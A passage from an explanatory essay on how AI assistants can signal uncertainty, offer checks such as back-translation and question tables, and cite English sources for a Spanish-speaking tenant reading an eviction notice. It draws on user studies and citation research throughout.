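A specific warning can give that information. There is also some reason to expect people to notice it, because the bilingual participants relied less on hedged answers than on plain ones. If the assistant hedges only the date, the tenant should become more careful about it without losing trust in the rest. But Rathi and colleagues showed people one short answer at a time. Someone reading a full page in Spanish might miss a single hedge, so the assistant should put the warning next to the date rather than at the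 end.

### The cost of warning about everything

Bo and colleagues used advice that was wrong about half the time, which makes warnings look more useful than they would be with a more accurate assistant. Suppose the advice is right 95% of the time and people respond to highlighting as they did on the logic questions. Out of 100 pieces of advice, highlighting would stop people from following about one wrong answer (18% of 5) and about 13 correct ones (14% of 95). Highlighting would be worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer did about 15 times as much harm as ignoring a correct one.

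The same figures give a rough rule for when a warning of this kind is worth adding:

> chance of error × 0.18 × harm of acting on a wrong answer > chance of being right × 0.14 × harm of ignoring a right answer

If the two harms are equal, the assistant should warn only when the chance of error is above 44%. If acting on a wrong answer is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 7%. These thresholds are only illustrations, because both numbers come from one logic task and the 0.14 is uncertain. But they show why a warning about the $1,800, which the assistant almost certainly copied correctly, would do more harm than good.

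The deadline is harder. A 15% chance of error is well above the 7% threshold, but the two harms may be close to equal, since a tenant who ignores a correct answer of "Wednesday" can lose the apartment just like one who trusts a wrong answer. A warning that only lowers trust could then leave the tenant worse off.

Participants in these experiments had an alternative when they rejected the advice. Those in Bo and colleagues' study had their own first answer, and those in Rathi and colleagues' study could look up the capital of Kiribati. The tenant has no first answer and can't look one up in the notice, so the assistant needs to pair its warning with something the tenant can do about it.

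Frequent warnings also lose their effect. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. They expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new users or in short interactions, and suggest showing one only where errors are particularly likely. Their own experiment couldn't measure this, because each person received only four pieces of advice. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year may no longer notice the disclaimer.

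If every line has a warning, even a tenant who reads them all can't tell that the deadline is less certain than the amount.

### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI's rules for its models include honesty about doubt. The company publishes these rules in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as including truthfulness about what the model is uncertain about. An earlier update, in August, had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

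Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue.

These requirements apply to all users, whether or not they can check the answer. They therefore don't fully protect the tenant, who could misread even an honest "probably".

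Two of the Spec's other values come closer to covering this. According to Newsroom America, facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care means attending to the circumstances of those affected. The tenant's inability to read the notice is one of those circumstances. Mowshowitz also quotes an instruction for the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information and overlooked consequences. An assistant that applied this to its own doubts would word them according to what the tenant is likely to do next.

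A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the document. It would also be useful to show the models' answers to people who can't read the source text and record what those people decide to do.

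### Three ways to word the deadline

Suppose the tenant sends the photo on a Friday evening, and the assistant assumes that the notice arrived that day. It could word the deadline in any of these ways, in Spanish:

| Approach | Wording |
|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Pay by Wednesday. AI can make mistakes, so check important information. |
| Verbal hedge | You probably have until Wednesday to pay. |
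| Specific warning | Pay by the end of Wednesday if you received this notice on Friday. I don't know which day you received it. If it was Thursday, you have only until Tuesday. |

With the disclaimer, the tenant would have to check something they can't read. The hedge is short and honest, but the tenant can't tell from it that the doubt is about the day the notice arrived, and its effect would depend on how Spanish speakers interpret *probablemente*. Replacing that word with a percentage would solve only the second problem.

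The evidence favors the specific warning, but only indirectly, because none of these experiments compared all three among people who couldn't read the original. The specific warning leaves the tenant with a question they can answer, since they know when the landlord gave them the notice. It also tells them what to do in either case, so they don't have to choose between trusting the assistant and ignoring it.

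If the tenant is still in the conversation, the assistant should ask which day the notice arrived and then give one date. The longer wording is for a tenant who may read the answer once and close the app. Either way, the assistant should state the $1,800 without a hedge, so that the tenant focuses on the date.

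## Checks a reader can make without knowing the source language

An assistant can warn the tenant only about doubts it has detected. If it misreads the notice and its estimates don't reflect the error, the tenant gets a confident answer and has to spot the mistake from the Spanish alone.

### How people judge a translation unaided

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. In the task, a fictional Spanish speaker had lost something in the museum, and visitors had to work out where the speaker had been. Each visitor read four short messages in Spanish with English translations. For each one, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and then learned whether their choice was right. The first and last translations were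 good, and the two in between contained errors.

Some of the errors were awkward but didn't point to the wrong picture, as in "I looked at the children's bros in the library room." Others were fluent and misleading. *Había varias pantallas chicas* means "There were several small screens", but *chicas* can also mean "girls", and the English translation was "There were several girls in glasses." One picture showed a display of screens and the other showed an audience watching a girl with glasses.

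The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error, and misleading translations didn't make their choices worse. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the awkward errors but not the fluent ones. The 63 with no Spanish didn't rate even the awkward translations significantly lower than the good ones. These last two groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. The type of error made no significant difference to how confident people were.

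The result for people with no Spanish is less certain than it sounds, because only about 21 of them saw each type of error. The result for people with some Spanish comes from a much larger group, and it suggests that a year or two of school English wouldn't protect the tenant from a mistranslation that reads fluently.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations because they couldn't evaluate them, rather than because they believed them. The task encouraged this to some extent, since visitors had to pick a picture and had no option to ask someone. Visitors who lost points because of a misleading translation more often reported comparing the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help those who weren't proficient in Spanish.

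Numerals are an exception. The tenant can check whether $1,800 and $300 appear in both the notice and the translation, which would expose a misread amount. This doesn't work for "three", which the notice spells out, or for "biweekly".

### Whether practice helps

People might learn to recognize a system's mistakes by using it often. *Measuring Users’ Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people and 16 questions. Participants heard a passage in French and saw an English machine translation of each sentence. They could replace any sentence with a professional translation, and a computer program then used the resulting English text to answer a multiple-choice question.

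Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, with points deducted for each sentence they replaced, and lost six points for a wrong answer. Replacing one sentence out of four reduced the reward to nine points. In 11 of the 16 passages, an error in the machine translation made the program answer wrongly, so participants did best by finding the faulty sentence and leaving the others alone.

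People with intermediate French improved by about 0.2 points per question, or roughly three points between the first question and the last. Fluent speakers improved almost as fast. The 13 people with basic French didn't improve on this measure, and they tended to replace more sentences as they went along.

The people with basic French had an average final score of 38.5, against 57 for the fluent speakers, and got 64% of the answers right. If every passage had four sentences and each faulty passage had one bad sentence, someone who replaced two sentences at random each time would score about 30 and get about 66% right. The people with basic French seem to have done only a little better than guessing.

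Participants learned fastest from output that was unnatural or incomplete, and from errors caused by noisy speech or similar-sounding words. Errors related to difficult topics were the hardest to learn from. This is a problem for someone reading a legal notice, where the translation of a specialized term can sound natural but be wrong.

An older pilot study had a similar result. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), Martindale and Carpuat showed 89 people a series of translated news passages, each followed by a correct human translation. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after an awkward passage. It didn't fall significantly after a fluent but misleading one, even once people had seen the correct version. However, only 28 people saw the misleading passage, and the researchers didn't check whether those people realized it had misled them.

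People in these experiments had the original in front of them or, in the pilot, saw a correct translation afterwards. Robertson and Díaz, in *Understanding and Being Understood*, came closer to the tenant's situation. They recorded 19 role-played chats in which each person saw only the translation of the other's messages. In one, a parent told a prospective nanny that a child had a cashew allergy and asked about training with an EpiPen. The nanny, reading in Igbo, took the message to mean that the child was stubborn and replied that they could handle it. The parent took this as an answer about the allergy. The nanny later said they had understood everything, and discovered the mistake only when they saw the original.

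Participants most often ignored the confusing part of a message (60 messages). They guessed at the meaning in 21 cases and asked for clarification in 20, which the tenant can't do because there is no one to ask.

### Four aids to judging a translation

If readers can't judge a translation unaided, the assistant could provide aids to help them. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) give the most detailed comparison of such aids in *Should I Share this Translation?*, based on answers from 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Participants imagined sharing official COVID-19 guidance they had read in English with a neighbor who spoke only Spanish. For each of 20 sentences, they saw the English and a Spanish translation and decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person.

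Five bilingual annotators had decided the correct answers. Half of the translations were unsafe, and the errors were planted. Most of the unsafe translations changed, dropped or added something important, while some of the safe ones had a harmless flaw such as a spelling mistake.

Participants first decided without help, then saw one of four aids and decided again:

- **Error highlights** marked suspect words in the Spanish in three colors, for minor, major and critical errors. They came from the quality estimation model xCOMET.
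- **A model's explanation** described the quality of the translation in fewer than three sentences. Llama-3 70B, an open model from 2024, wrote it.
- **Back-translation** showed the Spanish translated back into English by Google Translate.
- **A question table** listed questions about the sentence, with one answer taken from the English original and another from the back-translation. Matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue.

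The model wrote the questions in the table from a list of short facts in each English sentence. For a sentence saying that the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, it wrote "Who declared it a pandemic?" and "What was declared on 11 March 2020?" Each sentence had between two and three questions on average.

| Aid | Correct before the aid | Correct with the aid | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
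|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 14% | 10.0% |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 19% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 19% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 19% | 7.8% |

Every aid except the highlights improved accuracy significantly. People who received the question table were the most accurate, but they had also done best without help. Back-translation raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the question table by 10.6, and the difference between their final scores wasn't statistically significant. On this evidence the two are about equally useful to someone who reads the source.

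The last two columns show why the explanation did worse than back-translation or the question table. It led people to correct as many wrong decisions, but to abandon more right ones. An explanation gives a verdict, and someone who can't read Spanish has little basis for rejecting it. Back-translation and the question table gave people two English texts or two answers to compare.

The highlights were on the Spanish text, so participants could see that a word was suspect but not what it meant. One participant couldn't see them helping "anyone except people who already know Spanish". Participants also rated the highlights the most mentally demanding of the four aids.

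Ki and colleagues use "over-reliance" for a change from a right judgment to a wrong one, meaning that people relied too much on the aid. Relying too much on the translation itself, by accepting one that is unsafe, matters more to a reader. Without help, people were ready to share 49% of the unsafe translations, about what chance would produce. They accepted 45% with highlights, 38% with back-translation, 32% with the explanation and 31% with the question table.

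Half of the translations in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than a good assistant would produce. Suppose only five in 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way. Without help, they would send back two or three of the five unsafe translations and about 25 of the 95 safe ones. With a question table, they would send back three or four unsafe ones and about 14 safe ones. The table would mainly help people send back fewer safe translations, though most of those they sent back would still be safe.

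### Confidence-weighted accuracy

A person who shares a bad translation with full confidence is in more danger than one who shares it with misgivings. To reflect this, Ki and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5 and calculated their confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA):

> CWA = average of (+1 if the decision is right, −1 if it is wrong) × (confidence ÷ 5)

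A right decision with confidence 5 adds 1, a right decision with confidence 3 adds 0.6, and a wrong decision with confidence 4 subtracts 0.8. Someone who made these three decisions would score 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 0.27. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

The scores rose from 0.156 to 0.239 with highlights, 0.232 to 0.353 with the explanation, 0.188 to 0.388 with back-translation, and 0.282 to 0.488 with the question table. On unsafe translations, the average without help was only 0.024, and people's confidence was almost no indication of whether they were right.

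Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards overconfidence. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.20 by claiming full confidence in every decision, but only 0.12 by choosing 3 out of 5 each time. Anyone who is right more than half of the time can raise their score by sounding surer. An aid that increases confidence without improving decisions could therefore look helpful, which is a reason to check plain accuracy as well. In this experiment, the four aids ranked in the same order on both measures.

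### Earlier experiments with back-translation

Back-translation has had mixed results in earlier research. In *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, Zouhar and Bojar (2019) asked Czech speakers who didn't speak German to write questions in it. They found that back-translation worked very well for these users with translation systems of middling quality.

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with less encouraging results. Fifty-two English speakers wrote requests for web forms, such as a note to a hotel, and a system translated them into Czech or Estonian. The participants could reword the English until they were satisfied. Seeing a back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers didn't rate the resulting translations significantly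 higher.

Part of the reason may be that there was little to improve. The native speakers rated the translations 4.19 out of 5 on average, so extra confidence was often justified. The result is still a warning about aids in general, because people can find an aid reassuring even when it hasn't helped them.

The best evidence on dangerous errors comes from *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give patients Google Translate's Chinese version of 28 sentences from real discharge instructions. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw a quality estimation label, which described the translation as keeping all, most or only some of the meaning.

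The labels raised the physicians' confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation left it almost unchanged (7.9 before and 8.6 after). But physicians with back-translations were much better at catching the errors that could harm a patient:

| Sentence in the discharge instructions | Rejected with back-translation | Rejected with quality label |
|---|---|---|
| How to take two antibiotics | 94% | 53% |
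| The surgeons drained your knee | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | 89% | 40% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | 97% | 80% |
| Avoid certain painkillers | 31% | 23% |

Errors in the labels were part of the problem. Bilingual physicians judged nine translations to carry at least a moderate risk, and the quality estimation model rated two of those as fully consistent with the original. A physician who trusted those two labels would have handed over risky translations.

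Back-translation did less well overall because the physicians who used it were worse at recognizing good translations. A back-translation can introduce an error of its own, which makes a good translation look wrong. It can also hide an error in the original translation by correcting it on the way back.

These results seem compatible. Back-translation makes people more confident when they write simple messages that mostly translate well. Someone who knows what the original says can often spot a serious translation error in the back-translation.

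### What is left for someone who reads only the translation

All three experiments depend on participants who can read the source text. A physician who wrote "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" can see that a back-translation has a different meaning, and a shopper can see that a request has changed. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that people who read only the translation need a separate study, and that back-translation would not suit them.

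The assistant can still use back-translation and compare the result with the English notice, but the tenant then has to trust the assistant's comparison instead of making the check themselves.

The table shows how far researchers in these experiments tested each aid on people who can read the source and on people who can't.

| Aid | People who read the source | People who read only the translation |
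|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Tested, and helps to catch dangerous errors | Unsuitable |
| Question table | Tested, with the highest accuracy | Not tested |
| Model's explanation | Tested, but misleads more often | Not tested |
| Error highlights | Tested on text they couldn't read, with little benefit | Tested on four people with basic French |
| Second translation | Not tested | Not tested on documents |

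Error highlights are more promising for the tenant, because they would appear on Spanish words the tenant can read. Han and colleagues tried this by highlighting suspect words in the English translations. Across participants with all levels of French, the share of correct answers rose from 64.6% without highlights to 70% with them. But the average score fell from 46.9 to 38.5, because participants often paid to replace any sentence that contained a highlight, even if it would have done no harm. Han and colleagues describe this as over-reliance on the highlights.

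The four people with basic French who saw highlights did slightly better than the five who had no aid, scoring 41.8 against 39.6. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The highlights were also better than a real assistant could offer, because the researchers gave the quality estimation model a correct English text of what the speaker had said. An assistant with a correct Spanish version of the notice could give that to the tenant instead. Highlights made without a correct version would probably miss more errors and mark more correct words.

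Players in that game lost a few points when they asked for a professional translation, but asking for one could cost the tenant money and use up one of the three days. If the assistant highlights *cada dos semanas* ("every two weeks"), it should therefore explain its doubt so that the tenant can decide whether it is worth pursuing.

Seeing the source text in writing is unlikely to help. Han and colleagues gave some participants a written transcript of the French. Those with intermediate French improved a lot, but the four with basic French scored 34, lower than the group with no aid.

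### A question table for the notice

A question table can work for the tenant if both sets of answers are in Spanish. The assistant writes questions about what the tenant has to do, then answers them once from a photo of the English notice and once from the Spanish translation alone. It uses a separate conversation for each set so that one can't influence the other.

Suppose that the translation tells the tenant to pay or "cancel the lease" (*cancelar el contrato*) within three days, and that it translates "biweekly" as "every two weeks". The tenant would see this table in Spanish:

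| Question | Answer from the notice | Answer from the translation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you owe? | $1,800 | $1,800 | Yes |
| What must you do if you don't pay? | Move out | Cancel the lease | **No** |
| How long do you have? | Three days | Three days | Yes |
| How many payments are in the plan? | Six, of $300 each | Six, of $300 each | Yes |
| How often is a payment due? | Every two weeks | Every two weeks | Yes |

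The second row exposes a mistake that could have made the tenant lose the apartment. The tenant can see the mismatch without reading English but can't tell which answer is right. Ki and colleagues' participants could look at the English sentence when two answers differed, but the tenant needs the assistant to reread the notice and resolve the difference. The assistant should usually do this before it replies and send a corrected translation instead of a table, showing the tenant a mismatch only if rereading the notice doesn't settle it.

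The last row is more troublesome because the assistant read "biweekly" the same way both times. The answers match, so the table makes a doubtful reading look confirmed, and coloring the matches would make this worse. It is better to describe a match as "the translation agrees with how the assistant reads the notice" than to mark it correct.

The table also can't reveal errors in explaining the law, because it only compares two versions of the text. In the deadline row, "three days" is a correct translation, but the table doesn't show that weekends don't count.

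Ki and colleagues generated their questions from the original text, which works well for catching omissions. If the translation leaves out the payment plan, the question about payments can't be answered from it. But questions based on the original won't cover a late fee that the translation added. The assistant should therefore also write some questions from the translation and check whether the original notice contains the answers.

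Their software compared the wording of the answers after adjusting for small differences such as punctuation and capital letters. It would report a mismatch between *desalojar* and *desocupar*, so the tenant's table would need a model to compare meanings.

Another weakness is that the assistant also has to translate the answers from the English notice into Spanish for the tenant. Keeping those answers short and practical probably reduces the risk of a mistranslation. A model can easily mistranslate the phrase "quit the premises", but if it has to say what the tenant must do, it is more likely to answer correctly that the tenant must move out.

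Xiao and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether this kind of aid helps people draw the right conclusions from a translation, as their museum task required. That task would make a good test, because researchers could give people who don't know Spanish the English translation and a question table in English, and see whether they chose the right picture more often.

### A second translation

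The tenant could also ask another assistant to translate the same photo and compare the two Spanish versions, which requires no English. This works best with an assistant from a different developer. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2014 study of this idea by Xu, Gao and others, *Improving machine translation by showing two outputs*, but it looked at casual conversation rather than documents.

Comparing translations from two systems is less useful the more errors the systems share. If each system makes a critical error in five of 100 letters, and three of those errors are common to both, a tenant who compares the translations will notice a problem in only two of the five letters that the first system got wrong.

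Two good translations of a full page also differ in dozens of harmless ways. A tenant could spend an evening comparing synonyms and still overlook a missing line. It would be easier to ask both assistants the questions in the table and compare their answers, which would have far fewer differences in style.

When the answers differ, the tenant can often act safely without knowing which is right. If one assistant's answer is three days and the other's is thirteen, the tenant can plan for three. If one answer is that payments are due every two weeks and the other is twice a week, the tenant can wait to sign until someone has asked the landlord.

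## Citing passages the reader cannot read

Assistants often cite passages so that people can check their answers. If an assistant tells a tenant to pay by Wednesday and cites line 1 of a notice the tenant can't read, the tenant can find line 1 but can't tell whether it supports the answer. The citation can still be useful, mostly because it helps someone who can read the notice check the answer, but it can also make the tenant trust the answer more than they should.

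### What a citation can do for the tenant

The tenant can show line 1 to a bilingual relative, a court clerk or a lawyer. That person can then compare one English sentence with one Spanish sentence, without having to work out which part of the notice the assistant meant.

Two experiments suggest how much time this saves. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people took three times as long to verify cited sentences that GPT-4 had worded freely as to verify quoted ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged whether an AI's answers about three science articles were correct. Those who saw the three most relevant paragraphs took 33 seconds per answer, and those who had the full article took 46. The two groups were right about as often (83% and 86%, respectively). Everyone in both experiments could read the articles, so they correspond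 to the relative, who can read the document, rather than the tenant, who can't.

Citations also tie each statement to one passage. If the assistant must cite a line for everything it attributes to the notice, it has no line to cite for an invented late fee, and software can detect the missing citation before the tenant sees the answer.

### Citations and unearned trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether irrelevant citations also make people trust an answer. Their 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five links. For a little under half of those who saw links, the researchers had picked the links at random from earlier participants' questions.

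People trusted answers with links more than answers without, even when the links were random, though relevant links raised trust further. Five links had no more effect than one. People checked the links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. When they did check, they trusted answers with random links no more than answers without links. The tenant can't make this check because they can't read the cited passages.

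Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect among 4,927 US adults who read AI search results on questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Reference links raised trust by the same amount whether they were valid or were invented and broken. The effect was stronger for people without a college degree, which is a concern for readers like the caregivers Tse and colleagues interviewed, most of whom hadn't finished high school. But the links raised trust significantly on only three of the nine topics, and not on either of the health topics.

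A larger, newer experiment found a weaker effect on trust. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer with source icons, with one of several confidence indicators, or with neither. People trusted the version with source icons more than one with a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than the plain answer. They were also poor at recognizing errors, rating the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and the right ones 3.78. One of the wrong answers gave five times the correct starting dose of a blood pressure drug.

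So the size of the effect is uncertain and probably depends on the topic and on how prominent the citations are. Even among people who could check a citation, most don't. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every system, and their satisfaction stayed high.

*PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes research in which sources that people could verify reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. An English citation gives the tenant little of this protection, but may still reassure them.

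### How systems produce citations

A system can add citations while it writes the answer or afterwards. In the first method, the model writes a document number after a sentence, just as it writes any other word. In the second, the system drafts the whole answer, then searches the documents for passages that support each sentence and attaches them.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares generation-time and post-hoc citation on four sets of questions. It measures coverage, the share of the correct sources that appear in the answer, and correctness, which combines the share of the system's citations that are right with the share of all the right citations that the system gives.

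| Test | Coverage, during | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, during | Correctness, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions (ALCE) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| Long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| Scientific papers (REASONS) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Adding citations after writing the answer gave better coverage on all four tests than writing them during the answer. Two people graded samples of both. They judged that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of those with citations written during the answer. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses, and writing them during the answer where precision matters most.

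The fact-checking figures are hard to reconcile. A correctness score of 94% requires the system to give at least 89% of the right citations, but coverage, which seems to measure the same thing, is only 27%. Nearly all the methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so a current assistant would probably score higher in absolute terms.

Much of the improvement in that study came from searching for better sources. The notice is already in the conversation, so a search helps only with section 1161. For the notice, the difficulty is finding the right sentence. Citing a whole document is of little use when it is long, such as a 20-page lease. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models reliably identified the right document but were much worse at locating the exact passage. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and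 Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on the subject and found that most work cites whole documents or paragraphs, and only 12% cites single sentences.

A model can also give the right answer and cite only part of the evidence for it. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) measured this in 18 models, giving each about 20 documents per question and counting only the questions it answered correctly. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 cited it every time, and nearly all models with more than three billion parameters did so at least 95% of the time. On one set of questions that required two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the documents needed and Llama 3.3 70B only 49%. Most models cited too few documents. They were most likely to cite the one that contained the answer word for word and to leave out the ones that led to it.

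The tenant's deadline is a question of this kind. The answer, Wednesday, follows from the notice, section 1161 and the day the tenant received the notice. If the assistant cites only "within three days", a relative who checks the citation may count three days from Friday, get Monday and conclude that the correct answer is wrong.

Buchmann and Gurevych improved citations in six smaller models by combining each model's own choices with a search and with its attention values, which indicate how strongly it draws on each part of its input. An assistant can also reduce the problem by explaining in steps and citing a source for each step.

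### Whether the assistant used what it cites

A passage can support an answer that the model got from somewhere else. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model that knows from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer first and then cite any document that agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, although it looks the same as a faithful one. Citations added after the answer are unfaithful because they had no part in producing it.

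To test for this, the researchers took short phrases that the model Command R+ had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. The added words gave no information about the question, so a model that relied on the content should have had no reason to cite these documents. Command R+ cited them in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when the document was on the right topic but the model had not cited it before. This suggests that the model often chose citations by matching words. The researchers built these documents to attract citations, so the 57% figure is not an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

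van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar shortcut inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model with a relevant and an irrelevant document and swapped parts of its internal calculations between the two runs. Its decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The calculations at the point where it gave the answer were less important. This was a small model answering one-fact questions, so a larger assistant may work differently.

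The relative who checks line 1 only needs the line to support the answer. Faithfulness matters more when a document is unusual and nobody checks it. Suppose the landlord's notice gave five days. An assistant relying on its memory of three-day notices might write "three days" and still cite line 1, because the line mentions days and rent.

Wallat and colleagues suggest a test that a developer could adapt for this. If the relevant information in the cited document is changed, a model that relied on that document should give a different answer or use other evidence. The developer could change "three" to "five" in a copy of the notice and ask again in a new conversation. If the assistant still answered "three" and cited the notice, it probably hadn't used line 1.

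### When the authority is in the other language

The tenant asks in Spanish, but the notice and section 1161 are in English. A search may also return a Spanish page about eviction, which could be out of date or describe another state's law. The assistant has to choose which source to cite.

In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) measured how language affects that choice. They started with English questions and English documents that answered them, and had OpenAI's o3 write short reports with citations. After automatic checks, they kept 792 statements that each had one correct source. They gave six open models each statement up to the point where the citation number belonged, and recorded whether each model's next word was the right number. For each statement, they translated the correct document into eight languages in turn and left the others in English. Because the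 content stayed the same, any fall in accuracy came from the change of language or the translation.

Every model was less accurate in every language other than English. On average, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points when the correct document was in Spanish, 18 in Bengali and 24 in Swahili. Gemma 3 27B, the most accurate model on English documents, got 86% right in English, 80% in Spanish and 74% in Swahili. The drop was largest when the correct document was in the middle of the input.

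The researchers call this a preference for English, but it could partly reflect weaker reading of the other languages. In a separate test, models were given one relevant and one irrelevant document. They cited the relevant document less often when it was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English than when both were in English. Whatever the cause, an assistant helping an English speaker with a lease in Bengali may cite a general English page about tenancy instead of the lease.

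The tenant's case is the reverse. When Ki and colleagues translated the questions, the models tended to favor sources in the language of the question. In 28 of 48 model-language combinations, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the question's language and the others were in English. An assistant could therefore cite the Spanish page about eviction when the authority is the English statute. The size of this effect in current commercial assistants is unknown.

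The assistant should choose its sources by how authoritative they are before it writes the answer. The notice is the authority on what the landlord demands, and section 1161 is the authority on how to count the days. A Spanish page from the court can still be useful because the tenant can read it, so the assistant should check that it agrees with the statute and link to it as further reading.

### A four-part citation

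A citation can serve both the tenant and the person who checks it if it keeps four things separate. This example cites the first sentence of the notice and assumes that the tenant received the notice on a Friday and that no court holiday follows. The tenant would see the labels and the explanation in Spanish.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "Pay $1,800 or quit the premises within three days." |
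| Place | Page 1, line 1 |
| Close translation | *Pague $1,800 o desaloje el inmueble en un plazo de tres días.* |
| The assistant's explanation | You have until the end of Wednesday to pay. Weekends and court holidays don't count. The notice does not give this rule, which comes from section 1161 of California's Code of Civil Procedure. |

The explanation relies on section 1161, so it needs a second citation in the same format, with the statute's words on weekends and holidays, the subdivision number and a Spanish translation.

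The assistant should copy the English exactly, and an ordinary program should then search for the quotation in the text of the notice. A language model shouldn't do this check, because it might accept a quotation that is only similar. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for comparing research papers, accepts approximate matches, with a threshold of 0.6 on a scale based on shared words. That may be reasonable for research papers, but a legal notice needs an exact match, because "quit the premises within thirteen days" shares five of its six words with the notice's actual phrase.

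Requiring an exact match can also reject genuine quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations a model had taken from descriptions of plants and animals, and 90% matched word for word. Some of the rest failed only because the database stored quotation marks differently or because the words came from another part of the record. The program should therefore ignore differences in spacing and line breaks but not in words or numbers.

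*GRACE* (2026), which tests models on Canadian law, has a separate category for quotations that join pieces from different places. Lawyers often quote this way, joining a section's opening words to one of its paragraphs, for example, and a simple search would flag such quotations as invented. But joining pieces can also mislead. "Pay $1,800 within three days" uses only words from the notice but leaves out the option to move out. For a short notice, the assistant should quote the whole sentence. For section 1161, it should mark where it omits words, because the section's opening words would still match the text if the assistant joined them to the subdivision on nuisance.

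The program that finds the quotation can also record its page and line. This is safer than asking the model for the line number, since models are poor at locating exact passages. If the document is a photo, the assistant could also show the strip containing the quotation, so the reader can see the original print.

When a tenant can't read a notice in English, a close translation lets them see what a sentence says before the assistant explains the law. A relative who reads English can compare the translation with the original phrase by phrase, which is harder with a summary. Keeping the translation separate also shows the tenant that the notice gives three days and that the assistant worked out the Wednesday deadline.

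**The assistant's explanation.** The label matters because a quotation can make a conclusion look better supported than it is. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to support clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 provided one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The presence of a quotation is therefore weak evidence that it supports every detail of the claim.

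The experiment by Irons and colleagues gives another reason to keep the explanation separate. Its third group saw only a language model's explanation of each answer, without the article or the paragraphs. They accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were correct. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for people with the full article and 19% for those with the paragraphs.

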